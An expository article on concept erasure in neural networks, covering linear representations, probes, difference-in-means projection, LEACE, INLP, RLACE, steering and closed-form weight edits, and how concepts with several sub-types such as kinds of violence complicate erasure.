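# Concept erasure in neural networks when a concept has several different sub-types

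## What it means to erase a concept from a network

Concept erasure is the removal of one chosen property, called a concept, from what a neural network computes, with as little change as possible to the network's other abilities. The concept might be the gender of the person in a biography, the part of speech of a word, a copyrighted character, or violence in generated pictures. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the term is hard to define, and use it to mean a group of features, examples or words that share a property people can understand and locate inside the model. Many experiments use a simpler definition, in which a concept is a property of inputs or outputs that people can label, such as "violent" or "contains a chest tube". Many erasure methods depend on these labels because they start from one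 set of examples with the concept and another without it.

### Representations, directions and probes

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a vector, an ordered list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers, which is the input's representation at that layer. One can picture the vector as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Engineers usually call such vectors embeddings when they store them for later use.

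Concepts often correspond to directions in this space. The classic example dates from 2013, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) says it probably did much to make the idea popular. In the word vectors of a language model, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". The subtraction cancels what the words in each pair share, royalty in the first and humanity in the second, and leaves a vector that represents gender. If $u$ is a vector of length one in that direction, the inner product $x \cdot u$ measures how far a representation $x$ lies along it.

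The general claim behind the example is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states it compactly by writing a network's internal state as a sum, $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$, with one vector for each concept present. If this is right, erasing a concept looks easy, because one only has to find its vector and subtract it.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) partly explains why training would produce such a tidy arrangement. In its simplified model of language, a text such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines some concepts (royalty) and leaves others open (gender), which the next word then determines. A language model scores each candidate word by the inner product of a vector for the text and a vector for the word, so the log-odds of "king" against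 "queen" depend on the word vectors only through their difference. If the model has learned the same log-odds of male against female whatever the other concepts are, all the male–female differences must be parallel, at least within the space spanned by texts that leave gender open. Equal log-odds is a demanding condition, but it holds, for instance, when concepts occur independently of one another. Jiang and colleagues add a second argument that does not need this condition. They show that with the text vectors held fixed and a simplified training objective, gradient descent (the standard training procedure) itself aligns the differences. Both arguments concern the last layer of the network, as Lee and colleagues point out, and much erasure work is done on earlier layers.

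The evidence is mixed on whether networks represent each concept as a single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal among the features for which researchers have found a usable single vector, but calls the strong claim that every feature works this way almost certainly false for today's language models. Days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in some of them. A network may also arrange its representations along different categories from the ones people find natural, so the choice of label matters. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello, in which linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white ones in the network's representations with only 62–75% accuracy. When the experimenters relabelled the same stones as "mine" and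 "yours", accuracy rose to 99% at one of the middle layers.

The classifiers in that experiment are probes. A probe is a separate classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's representations while the network stays frozen. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the vector's entries and compare it with a threshold, are a common choice, partly because a more flexible probe can memorise its training examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments in which researchers shuffled the labels at random, so that only memorisation could help, and nonlinear probes tended to do worryingly well. He also stresses that a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the representation, not that the network uses it.

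### Where an edit can act

An edit to the representation at run time changes the vector at some layer before the rest of the network uses it. The edit is usually a projection, a linear map that removes the part of the vector lying along one or more chosen directions. The same operation works on stored embeddings before their owner shares them. It takes little compute. Because it leaves the network's weights (the numbers fixed by training) unchanged, it gives little protection against anyone who holds the weights of a running model and can switch the edit off.

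Editing the weights makes the change permanent. Some methods edit them through further training, and others use a formula that gives the new weights in one step. Gur-Arieh and colleagues split the weight vectors that store much of a language model's knowledge into finer components, then suppress those that belong to the target concept. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) focuses on an easily overlooked part of the model, the table that holds a starting vector for each word or word fragment.

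Erasure methods for image generators can also intervene in the generation process. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it over many steps. At each step, a network predicts the remaining noise, guided by the user's prompt. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) surveys the components that erasure methods alter: the text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, the cross-attention layers that link those vectors to regions of the picture, and the denoising network. Steering methods leave these components unchanged and adjust the noise prediction instead. Standard guidance computes the prediction with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference. A steering method also computes what the unwanted concept would contribute to the prediction and subtracts it at every step. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure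 in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach.

These places can overlap. For instance, some image methods change the prompt's vectors at run time, which is effectively an edit to a representation.

### Reasons for erasing

Fairness was an early reason for erasing concepts. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) imagined a search engine that uses word vectors to rank computer science students' web pages. In the vectors they studied, computing terms were closer to male names than to female names, so the engine would rank John's page above Mary's if the two pages were otherwise identical.

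Stored embeddings also raise a privacy concern. Hospitals increasingly share embeddings instead of X-ray images, because embeddings are smaller and save the recipient computation. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider chest X-ray embeddings released for detecting pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung. These embeddings also reveal whether the patient had a chest tube, and so disclose past invasive treatment that the recipient had no permission to learn about.

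Erasure can also test whether a network uses a concept, whereas a probe only shows that information about the concept is present. If the network relies on the concept, removing it should hurt performance. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's final representations lowered its accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing an equal number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe recovered information about where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). In these runs BERT could see the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3% without part-of-speech information, and by less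 than one point without information about where phrases begin.

Such tests are still used. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that erasing negation at BERT's sixth layer cut accuracy on a behavioural test from 59% to 45.7%. But the tests depend on a clear idea of what it would mean for the concept to be absent. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain language models, applies erasure only to its medical data, where a symptom can plainly be absent. It treats erasure as ill-defined for gender or occupation, because removing one value leaves open which other value should replace it.

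The remaining motive is to stop a model from producing something. For image generators, the targets include nudity, graphic violence, the likenesses of celebrities and the styles of particular artists. For language models, the target is often knowledge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for children that should not discuss guns. This aim overlaps with machine unlearning, which originally meant undoing the influence of particular training examples, such as the records of a person who has asked for their deletion. Concept erasure aims to remove a concept regardless of which examples the model learned it from.

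How complete an erasure must be depends on its purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether BERT uses parts of speech learns something even if the removal is incomplete. But a company that promises an image generator without violence has broken that promise if the generator still produces one kind of violence, even if the erasure works well on average across all kinds.

### From word vectors to image generators

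Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with word vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on Google News. They took ten pairs such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, computed the difference within each pair, and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. They then set the component along this direction to zero for words that should be gender-neutral, such as "receptionist", but kept it for words like "queen" that are gendered by definition. They wrote that the differences "are not parallel in practice", because each pair has its own associations and some words have a second meaning, such as "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation". They allowed for a gender subspace of more than one dimension but used a single direction.

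Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the gender bias had survived. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest original bias and trained a nonlinear classifier on the edited vectors of 1,000 of them. It predicted the gender association of the other 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% on the unedited vectors. Grouping the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters, without using labels, reproduced the male–female split with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. The bias survived because deleting one direction out of 300 barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" was no longer associated with "she" along the gender direction, but its vector was still close to those of "receptionist" and "caregiver", which had had the same association. The creators of the gender direction had treated it as the whole of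 the bias, although it was only a good measure of it.

To remove more of a concept, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method trains a linear probe for the concept, deletes the direction the probe relies on, and repeats the process on what is left until no linear probe does better than guessing. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear probe's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%. The type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used also fell to chance, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues also noted that removing a concept across a whole dataset does not guarantee removing it within each group. For example, even when gender cannot be predicted across a whole collection of biographies, a probe may still recover it among the nurses alone.

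*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that the linear goal does not require thirty-five rounds. A single projection, computed from the average vectors of the two classes, hid gender from linear predictors about as well and disturbed the remaining structure less. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear predictor of a concept can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have the same average representation. They called this state linear guardedness and derived the edit that reaches it with the smallest average change. They also applied this edit, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), at every layer of large language models in turn. Later work has tried to remove the nonlinear information that remains. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), for example, scores its method by how much of the concept a new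 classifier can still recover and by how useful the representations remain for another task.

From 2023, concept erasure spread quickly to image generators, and work on language models expanded from attributes like gender to whole bodies of knowledge. Grammatical gender or the presence of a chest tube is a fairly compact property, but a newer target such as "violence" covers many scenes that look nothing alike.

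### One label, several kinds of violence

Violence in generated images can mean bloodshed, gunfights or riots, which are sub-types, or labelled kinds, of one concept. A picture of a wound and one of a burning street are both violent, but they share few visual features, and a model may well represent them differently. Cai and colleagues show examples in which two earlier erasure methods mainly suppress bloodshed, while gunfights and riots still appear.

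Suppose an engineer gathers violent and non-violent examples, fits one edit to the label "violence", and checks the result against the same label. Both the fit and the check pool all three kinds of violence, so the check does not show how the edit affects each kind.

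## Removing a concept with one direction

The simplest edit for a single label starts from two averages. Let $x$ be a representation, and let the label $z$ be 1 for an input with the concept and 0 for an input without it. An engineer averages the representations in each class to get $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, then subtracts one from the other:

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0 .$$

The vector $\delta$ is the difference-in-means direction. Dividing it by its length gives a vector $r$ of length one, and the edit is the orthogonal projection

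$$x' = x - (x\cdot r)\,r .$$

The edit subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along $r$ and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. For example, if $r=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $x=(2,\,1)$, then $x\cdot r=2$ and $x'=(0.8,\,-0.6)$, which has no component along $r$. The edit acts on averages the same way it acts on single vectors. The two class means differ by $\delta$, which lies along $r$, so they coincide after the edit.

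A trained linear probe would also supply a direction, but a blog post on the difference in means by EleutherAI, a research group whose members helped develop LEACE, gives a reason to prefer $\delta$. The labels may not quite match the concept that the network uses. For example, labels for "true statement" may include common human misconceptions. Suppose the network detects its own version of the concept through some unknown linear score $\beta\cdot x+\alpha$, and this score predicts the human label at least a little better than a constant guess. Then $\beta\cdot\delta$, the gap between the two classes' average scores, must be positive, because a score that is no higher on average for examples with the concept cannot beat a constant. Moving a representation along $\delta$ therefore raises every such score. For any direction not parallel to $\delta$, some score of this kind would fall.

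### The condition for linear guardedness

Linear guardedness holds if and only if the class means are equal, by the *LEACE* theorem mentioned above. The theorem holds for any convex loss function. An equivalent condition is that every component of the representation has zero covariance with the label.

Equal class means imply guardedness. With a convex loss, replacing each example's score with the average score of its class never raises the expected loss. For a linear predictor, that average is the score of the class mean. If all the means coincide, every class therefore gets the same average score, and the predictor cannot achieve a lower loss than the best constant predictor. Conversely, if the means differ, tilting the best constant predictor slightly along $\delta$ lowers the cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers.

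The covariance condition restates the condition on the means. If a share $p$ of the examples have the concept, then, as EleutherAI shows in a second post,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,z) = p(1-p)\,\delta .$$

The covariance is zero exactly when $\delta$ is zero, provided that both classes occur in the data.

### LEACE

Orthogonal projection meets the condition but may change the representations more than necessary. LEACE, the affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) that meets it with the smallest mean squared change, is

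$$x' = x - W^{+}\,P\,W\,(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the representations. The factors act from right to left:

- $W$ whitens the centred vector. It rescales and mixes the coordinates so that they become uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations, $W$ is the inverse of its square root.
- $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened representation covaries with the label. It keeps only the part of the vector that a linear predictor could use.
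- $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, which returns this part to the original coordinates. (The superscript marks a pseudoinverse, which acts as an ordinary inverse wherever the data vary.)

Subtracting the result from $x$ removes the linear information about the concept.

The number of directions $P$ covers depends on the covariance with the label. For a binary label, this covariance is a single vector, $p(1-p)\,\delta$, so $P$ covers only the direction $W\delta$, or none if the means are already equal. LEACE therefore removes at most one direction, however varied the examples within each class. With $k$ classes, it removes at most $k-1$ directions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

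For a binary label and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies, and the two edits become easy to compare:

$$\text{projection: } x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top x}{\delta^\top\delta}\,\delta
\qquad
\text{LEACE: } x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta .$$

Projection and LEACE both move the representation along $\delta$, but by different amounts. Projection removes everything along $\delta$, including variation unrelated to the concept. LEACE uses the correlations in $\Sigma$ to calculate how much of that variation other features explain, and keeps that part.

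A small example from *LEACE* shows the difference. Each representation has two coordinates. The first, $x_1$, is 1 or −1 at random, regardless of the concept. The second is $x_1+1$ if the concept is present and $x_1-1$ if it is absent. With both classes equally common, this gives four equally likely points:

| Concept | Original | After projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
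| absent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| present | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| absent | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so $\delta=(0,2)$, and projection sets the second coordinate to zero. For LEACE, the overall mean is zero and

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta=(-2,\,2),\qquad \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta=4 .$$

The fraction in the formula is therefore $(x_2-x_1)/2$, and subtracting that multiple of $(0,2)$ turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(x_1,x_1)$. Both LEACE and projection make the class means equal. The second coordinate contained a copy of $x_1$ as well as the concept, and LEACE keeps that copy while projection removes it. The mean squared change is therefore 1 for LEACE, compared with 2 for projection.

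In real networks, LEACE can do much less damage than an orthogonal method. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of several language models, working from the first layer to the last because each edit changes what later layers receive. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal, an orthogonal method that, for a binary label, is the same as projecting out $\delta$. They measured the damage in bits per byte of text, where a higher number means worse prediction. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, LEACE raised this number from 0.69 to 1.73. The orthogonal method raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that knows only how common each token is. Deleting random directions made no difference. An experimenter using only the orthogonal method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

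LEACE can lengthen vectors, which an orthogonal projection never does, and in early runs the representations at some layers grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection just enough to keep the total variance from rising. The blend still guards the label, because any weighted average of two maps that meet the covariance condition also meets it.

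LEACE leaves the overall mean $\mu$ unchanged, so both class means move to $\mu$. If half of the fitting examples are violent, $\mu$ is halfway between the original violent and non-violent means. This suits a fair classifier, which only needs the classes to be indistinguishable, but it suits an image generator less well, where the aim is to change violent content and leave peaceful content alone.

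### INLP and RLACE

INLP repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the probe's direction. It often needs many rounds because the direction that best predicts a label is generally not the one whose removal hides the label. In the four-point example, the best linear predictor of the concept is $x_2-x_1$, so INLP first deletes the direction $(-1,1)$. The class means still differ afterward, at $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(-0.5,\,-0.5)$. A second round makes them equal, but it deletes the only remaining direction, which removes $x_1$ along with the concept.

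Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that INLP can remove more directions than necessary when the predictor is a linear regression. Their replacement, RLACE, treats erasure as a game between two players. One deletes a fixed number of directions to make the predictor's loss as high as possible, and the other fits the best linear predictor to what remains. For classifiers, the solution has no exact formula, so RLACE approximates it by having the players take turns making small improvements.

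They tested both methods on BERT's representations of short biographies, from which a linear probe could predict the person's gender with 99.3% accuracy. Deleting one direction with RLACE reduced this to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. The accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession barely changed, from 79.1% to 78.9%. One round of INLP left gender accuracy at 99.0%. A hundred rounds reduced it to 53.2% but also lowered profession accuracy to 71.9%. On the same kind of data, Belrose and colleagues found that RLACE came close to perfect erasure, while LEACE achieved it and ran about a hundred times faster.

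Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues also applied RLACE directly to the pixels of small grey-scale photographs of faces, where the effect of an edit is visible. Removing a single direction stopped linear classifiers from detecting glasses, and it did so by drawing something like sunglasses on every face. Linear guardedness requires only that a linear predictor cannot distinguish examples with the concept from examples without it, and adding the concept to every example is one way to achieve that.

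### Steering as erasure

Steering changes the behaviour of language models and image generators by adding a multiple of a "steering vector", often the difference in means $\delta$, to their representations during generation. Adding the same vector to every representation erases nothing in the sense of the theorem, because it shifts both class means equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. To erase a concept, steering instead subtracts each representation's own component along the vector, which gives the projection $x-(x\cdot r)\,r$, where $r$ is the steering vector scaled to unit length.

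Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that this mode is the special case of LEACE for standardised data, in which the representations have a mean of zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated, each with a variance of one. This follows from the binary formula above, since the LEACE expression reduces to the projection when $\mu=0$ and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix.

Representations in real networks are rarely standardised. When they are not, steering in erasure mode still equalises the class means, but not with the smallest possible change. An experiment in the same paper gives some idea of how much extra change results, although it switches concepts rather than erasing them. Switching subtracts twice the component, which reflects the representation to the other side. When Gaintseva and colleagues turned horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, plain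 steering also changed pictures of cows, by 42.7 on a standard distance between sets of images, compared with 25.2 for the version that takes correlations into account. Plain steering also changed pictures of dogs and pigs more, but it changed pictures of legislators slightly less (24.6 against 28.2).

### Single updates to the weights

An edit to a representation can often move into the weights. Suppose that a layer computes its output as $y = Mx + b$, where $M$ is a weight matrix and $b$ a constant vector. Projecting $r$ out of the output gives

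$$(I-rr^\top)\,y = (I-rr^\top)M\,x + (I-rr^\top)\,b .$$

The engineer can therefore replace $M$ with $(I-rr^\top)M$ and $b$ with $(I-rr^\top)b$, so the model needs no extra step at run time. The change to the matrix, $-r\,(r^\top M)$, has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. Gaintseva and colleagues fold LEACE into the weights in the same way.

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) introduced ProFS, which uses this kind of edit to reduce toxic language. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) treats ProFS as a representative example of editing by formula. ProFS takes the differences between the representations of paired toxic and non-toxic texts. It removes a component that mostly reflects frequent, harmless words, so that the edit does not disturb the model's handling of ordinary text, and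 then finds the few directions that account for most of the remaining variation. Finally, it multiplies selected weight matrices by $I-VV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are these directions. With one column, this is the formula above. The edit stops only the selected matrices from writing the toxic directions, so other layers can still write them.

Image generators allow a different kind of update, because their prompts pass through a small set of matrices. In cross-attention, one matrix turns each prompt vector $c$ into a key, which helps to decide which regions of the picture respond to it, and another turns it into a value, which supplies what those regions receive. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), usually shortened to UCE, changes these matrices so that the unwanted prompt produces the output of a harmless one. If $M$ is the old matrix, UCE looks for the new matrix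 $M'$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i\in E}\|M'c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\|M'c_j - Mc_j\|^2 .$$

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase and the second over the concepts to preserve. The target $v_i^*$ is $Mc_i^*$, the old output for a replacement concept (*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, 2024). To erase "violence", an engineer might use the output for "a peaceful scene". In practice, UCE adds a third term that discourages any change to the weight matrix. *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that this term also guarantees that the matrix in the solution has an inverse.

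Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step. For a single erased concept $c$ it is

$$M' = M + (v^*-Mc)\;c^\top (K+cc^\top)^{-1},\qquad K=\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top+\lambda I ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the third term. The update is again one column times one row, so it has rank one. The column gives the direction in which outputs move, from the old output for the erased concept towards its replacement. The row decides how far the output for each prompt moves. For a prompt vector $q$, the shift is

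$$M'q - Mq = \frac{c^\top K^{-1}q}{1+c^\top K^{-1}c}\,(v^*-Mc).$$

Suppose there are no concepts to preserve, $\lambda=0.1$, and all prompt vectors have length one. The output for the erased prompt then moves 91% of the way to its replacement. The output for a prompt whose inner product with $c$ is 0.3 moves by only 27% of the full displacement from the erased prompt's original output to the replacement. Every output that changes moves parallel to this displacement.

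The formula is popular largely because it is fast. According to *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), edits of this type take a few seconds, while methods that optimise step by step take minutes or hours. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one extension of the formula that removes up to 100 concepts at once and another that makes more than 1,000 changes together. Each additional concept can raise the rank of the update by one. According to *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), each addition can also increase the error on the preserved concepts, because erasure and preservation depend on the same update.

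A third weight edit needs no prompt vectors or representations. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the original:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}},\qquad \theta' = \theta_{\text{original}} - \lambda\tau .$$

To make a language model less toxic, an engineer first trains a copy of it on toxic text. The task vector is the copy's weights minus the original weights. Subtracting a multiple of this vector from the original weights changes them in the opposite direction. This is also an edit along a single direction, but the direction lies in the space of all the model's weights, and the change to any one weight matrix need not have rank one.

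Fine-tuning on toxic text makes a model more toxic, but it also changes how the model handles sentences in general, and subtraction reverses both changes. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction could not reduce toxicity in Llama-2-7B effectively without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. The paper instead compared the toxic task vector with those of seven models fine-tuned on unrelated material, such as physics books and Roman novels. It then subtracted only the part unique to toxicity, and performance on the other tasks held up.

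Neither UCE nor task-vector subtraction enforces equal class means, so the theorem on linear guardedness does not cover them. UCE finds the best compromise for the prompts on its two lists. Task-vector subtraction has no formal target, and only testing can show what it removed.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even where the theorem applies, it covers only linear predictors. Suppose a one-dimensional representation is always 0 when the concept is present, and is 1 or −1 with equal chance when it is absent. Both classes have a mean of zero, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, but a rule that checks the distance from zero is right every time. Similarly, after RLACE reduced linear probes to chance on word vectors, two kinds of nonlinear classifier still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise passing the edited vectors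 only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network. An edit at a middle layer of a language model does not meet that condition, because the later layers are nonlinear.

An edit can even make nonlinear recovery easier. If the engineer knows each example's label when editing, a more precise version of LEACE can shift the example by exactly the amount needed to make the class means equal, $x'=x+(p-z)\,\delta$. But the shift depends on the label, so it leaves a trace of it. EleutherAI found in preliminary experiments that networks trained from scratch on such data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE avoids this risk because it applies the same map to every example and so cannot add information about the label. Some methods, such as the one in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), try to match the classes' whole distributions,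 not just their means. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can defeat every nonlinear predictor without damaging the representation, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data were generated.

The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit the edit. The engineer has to estimate the formula's class means and covariance matrix from a sample. Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 examples for the covariance with each concept and 50,000 for $\Sigma$. On new inputs the true means will differ a little from the estimates, and by more if the inputs come from a different source. As He and colleagues point out, LEACE's formula guarantees that a linear probe trained on the edited fitting data performs at chance, so that result is no evidence about new data. To check new data, the engineer has to test a probe on examples left out of the fit.

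Finally, the theorem covers only the label used to fit the edit. After He and colleagues erased the chest-tube label from chest X-ray embeddings, chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The same limit applies to sub-types of a concept. An edit fitted to "violence" makes the average violent picture match the average peaceful one, but the average gunfight picture may still differ from them.

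## Ways in which a concept can be heterogeneous

Suppose that an engineer has divided "violence" into bloodshed, gunfights and riots. Let $\mu_0$ be the average representation of the non-violent examples and $\mu_s$ the average for sub-type $s$. The sub-type shifts the representation by

$$\delta_s=\mu_s-\mu_0,$$

and the cosine of the angle between two shifts measures how closely their directions agree:

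$$\cos(\delta_s,\delta_t)=\frac{\delta_s\cdot\delta_t}{\|\delta_s\|\,\|\delta_t\|}.$$

The cosine between two shifts is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A concept is heterogeneous when the cosine is clearly below 1 for some pairs of sub-types. Differences in length do not count, because if riots shift the representation twice as far as gunfights but in the same direction, one projection removes both shifts. The cosines can vary from layer to layer, and they depend on which sub-types the engineer labelled.

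Sampling noise makes measured cosines too low, because an average over a few examples points in a slightly wrong direction. To check how large this effect is, the engineer can split the gunfight examples and their comparison examples in half and compute a direction from each half. If these two directions have a cosine of only 0.8, a cosine of 0.8 between the gunfight and riot directions is no evidence of heterogeneity.

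The comparison examples can make the cosines between shifts too high, because the same $\mu_0$ is subtracted from every sub-type's average. If $\mu_0$ and the averages of two sub-types are perpendicular to one another and equally long, the two shifts have a cosine of 0.5, even though the averages have a cosine of 0. This can be fixed by using a separate, matched comparison set for each sub-type, such as ordinary street scenes for gunfights and peaceful marches for riots.

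### Four cases that are easy to confuse

Two concepts can have similar cosines for different reasons, so the engineer needs other diagnostics. One is to train a probe on one sub-type and test it on another. Another is to pair each example of the concept with a similar example that lacks it, subtract, and cluster the differences by direction. Clustering doesn't require sub-type labels, so it can reveal sub-types that nobody thought to label. The table shows the pattern to expect in each case.

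| Case | Cosines between shifts | Probe transfer | Clusters of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core: sub-types have a common part plus parts of their own | Clearly positive for every pair | Works, but more weakly | Groups that lean in a common direction |
| Label only: sub-types share little except the name | Near zero | Close to chance | Groups with no common direction |
| Context-dependent: one concept, represented differently in different contexts | High within a context, lower between contexts | Varies, and can mislead | Groups that match the contexts |
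| Conflated: two correlated concepts under one label | Depend on how often the second concept is present | Fails where the two concepts come apart | Groups that match combinations of the two concepts |

Mammals and birds are sub-types of "animal" with a shared core. Each sub-type's shift is the sum of a common vector $c$ and its own vector $p_s$, so $\delta_s=c+p_s$. If $c$ and the two $p_s$ vectors all have length one and are perpendicular to one another, the two shifts have a cosine of 0.5, which a poor choice of comparison examples can also produce. A probe that scores examples along the mammal shift gives average scores of 2 for mammals, 1 for birds and 0 for everything else. It therefore ranks birds above non-animals, but a threshold halfway between 0 and 2 misses about half of the birds. Comparing the scores themselves is a better measure of transfer than accuracy at a fixed threshold,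 which understates it.

A website's label "prohibited content" might be a label-only concept if it covers spam, nudity and stolen passwords. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post, gives a more extreme example, a made-up category that includes "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". Near-zero cosines are easy to recognise in a large space, because the cosine between random directions in $d$ dimensions has an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions. The accuracy of a probe trained on all the sub-types together is less informative, because the probe can detect every sub-type by combining several unrelated directions into one score. A better test is to leave one sub-type out of the training data and test the probe on it.

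In the context-dependent case, the labels divide the situations in which the concept occurs rather than the concept itself. Each context $k$ therefore has examples both with and without the concept, and the engineer can compute a separate difference in means for each, $\delta_k=\mu_{1,k}-\mu_{0,k}$. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied a concept of this kind, the relation of belonging to a larger category, as Osaka belongs to Japan and Babe Ruth to baseball players. They trained linear maps from the representation of a member to that of its category, with separate maps for places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They then used the maps to edit representations. For "Paris", they subtracted a vector for "part of France" and added one for "part of Germany". An edit succeeded if the model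 then assigned a higher probability to Germany than to France.

Within a single domain, the maps identified the right category for 52–93% of test items in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and the edits succeeded in 35–67% of cases. When Sakata and colleagues trained a map on one domain and tested it on another, its accuracy often stayed fairly high, but the edits succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. A probe that works in both domains therefore does not show that the network uses the same direction in both, and an engineer who fits an erasure on places and checks it on people with a probe could wrongly conclude that it does.

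Pneumothorax and chest tubes, from the X-ray example above, are easy to conflate because doctors treat pneumothorax with chest tubes. Suppose that 80% of patients with pneumothorax have a tube, compared with 10% of other patients, and that the two conditions add separate vectors $a$ and $b$ to the representation. The difference in means for the label "pneumothorax" is then

$$\delta=a+(0.8-0.1)\,b=a+0.7\,b .$$

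Much of this direction reflects the tube rather than pneumothorax. The engineer can find $a$ by comparing patients with and without pneumothorax among those who have no tube, and $b$ by comparing patients with and without a tube among those with the same diagnosis. This requires enough patients with each combination of diagnosis and tube status, so it would not work if every pneumothorax patient in the dataset had a tube.

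### Parent and child concepts

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what a shared core should look like in the last layer of a language model. Because the model scores words by their inner products with the text vector, adding a vector $v$ to the text vector changes the log-odds of word $y_1$ against word $y_0$ by

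$$v\cdot\big(g(y_1)-g(y_0)\big),$$

where $g(y)$ is the vector for word $y$. The change is the same for every text.

Park and colleagues require the vector for "animal" to make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of different animals. If it also favoured mammals over birds, it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". The expression above must therefore be zero for any two animal words, so they all have the same inner product with the animal vector. Under this requirement, all animal words, such as "cat" and "dog", count as animals to the same degree.

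This condition determines how parent and child concepts fit together. After a whitening step like the one in LEACE, the vector for a child concept is the parent's vector plus a perpendicular part:

$$\ell_{\text{mammal}}=\ell_{\text{animal}}+m,\qquad \ell_{\text{bird}}=\ell_{\text{animal}}+b,\qquad \ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot m=\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot b=0 .$$

The difference between the two children is $m-b$, so it is also perpendicular to the parent.

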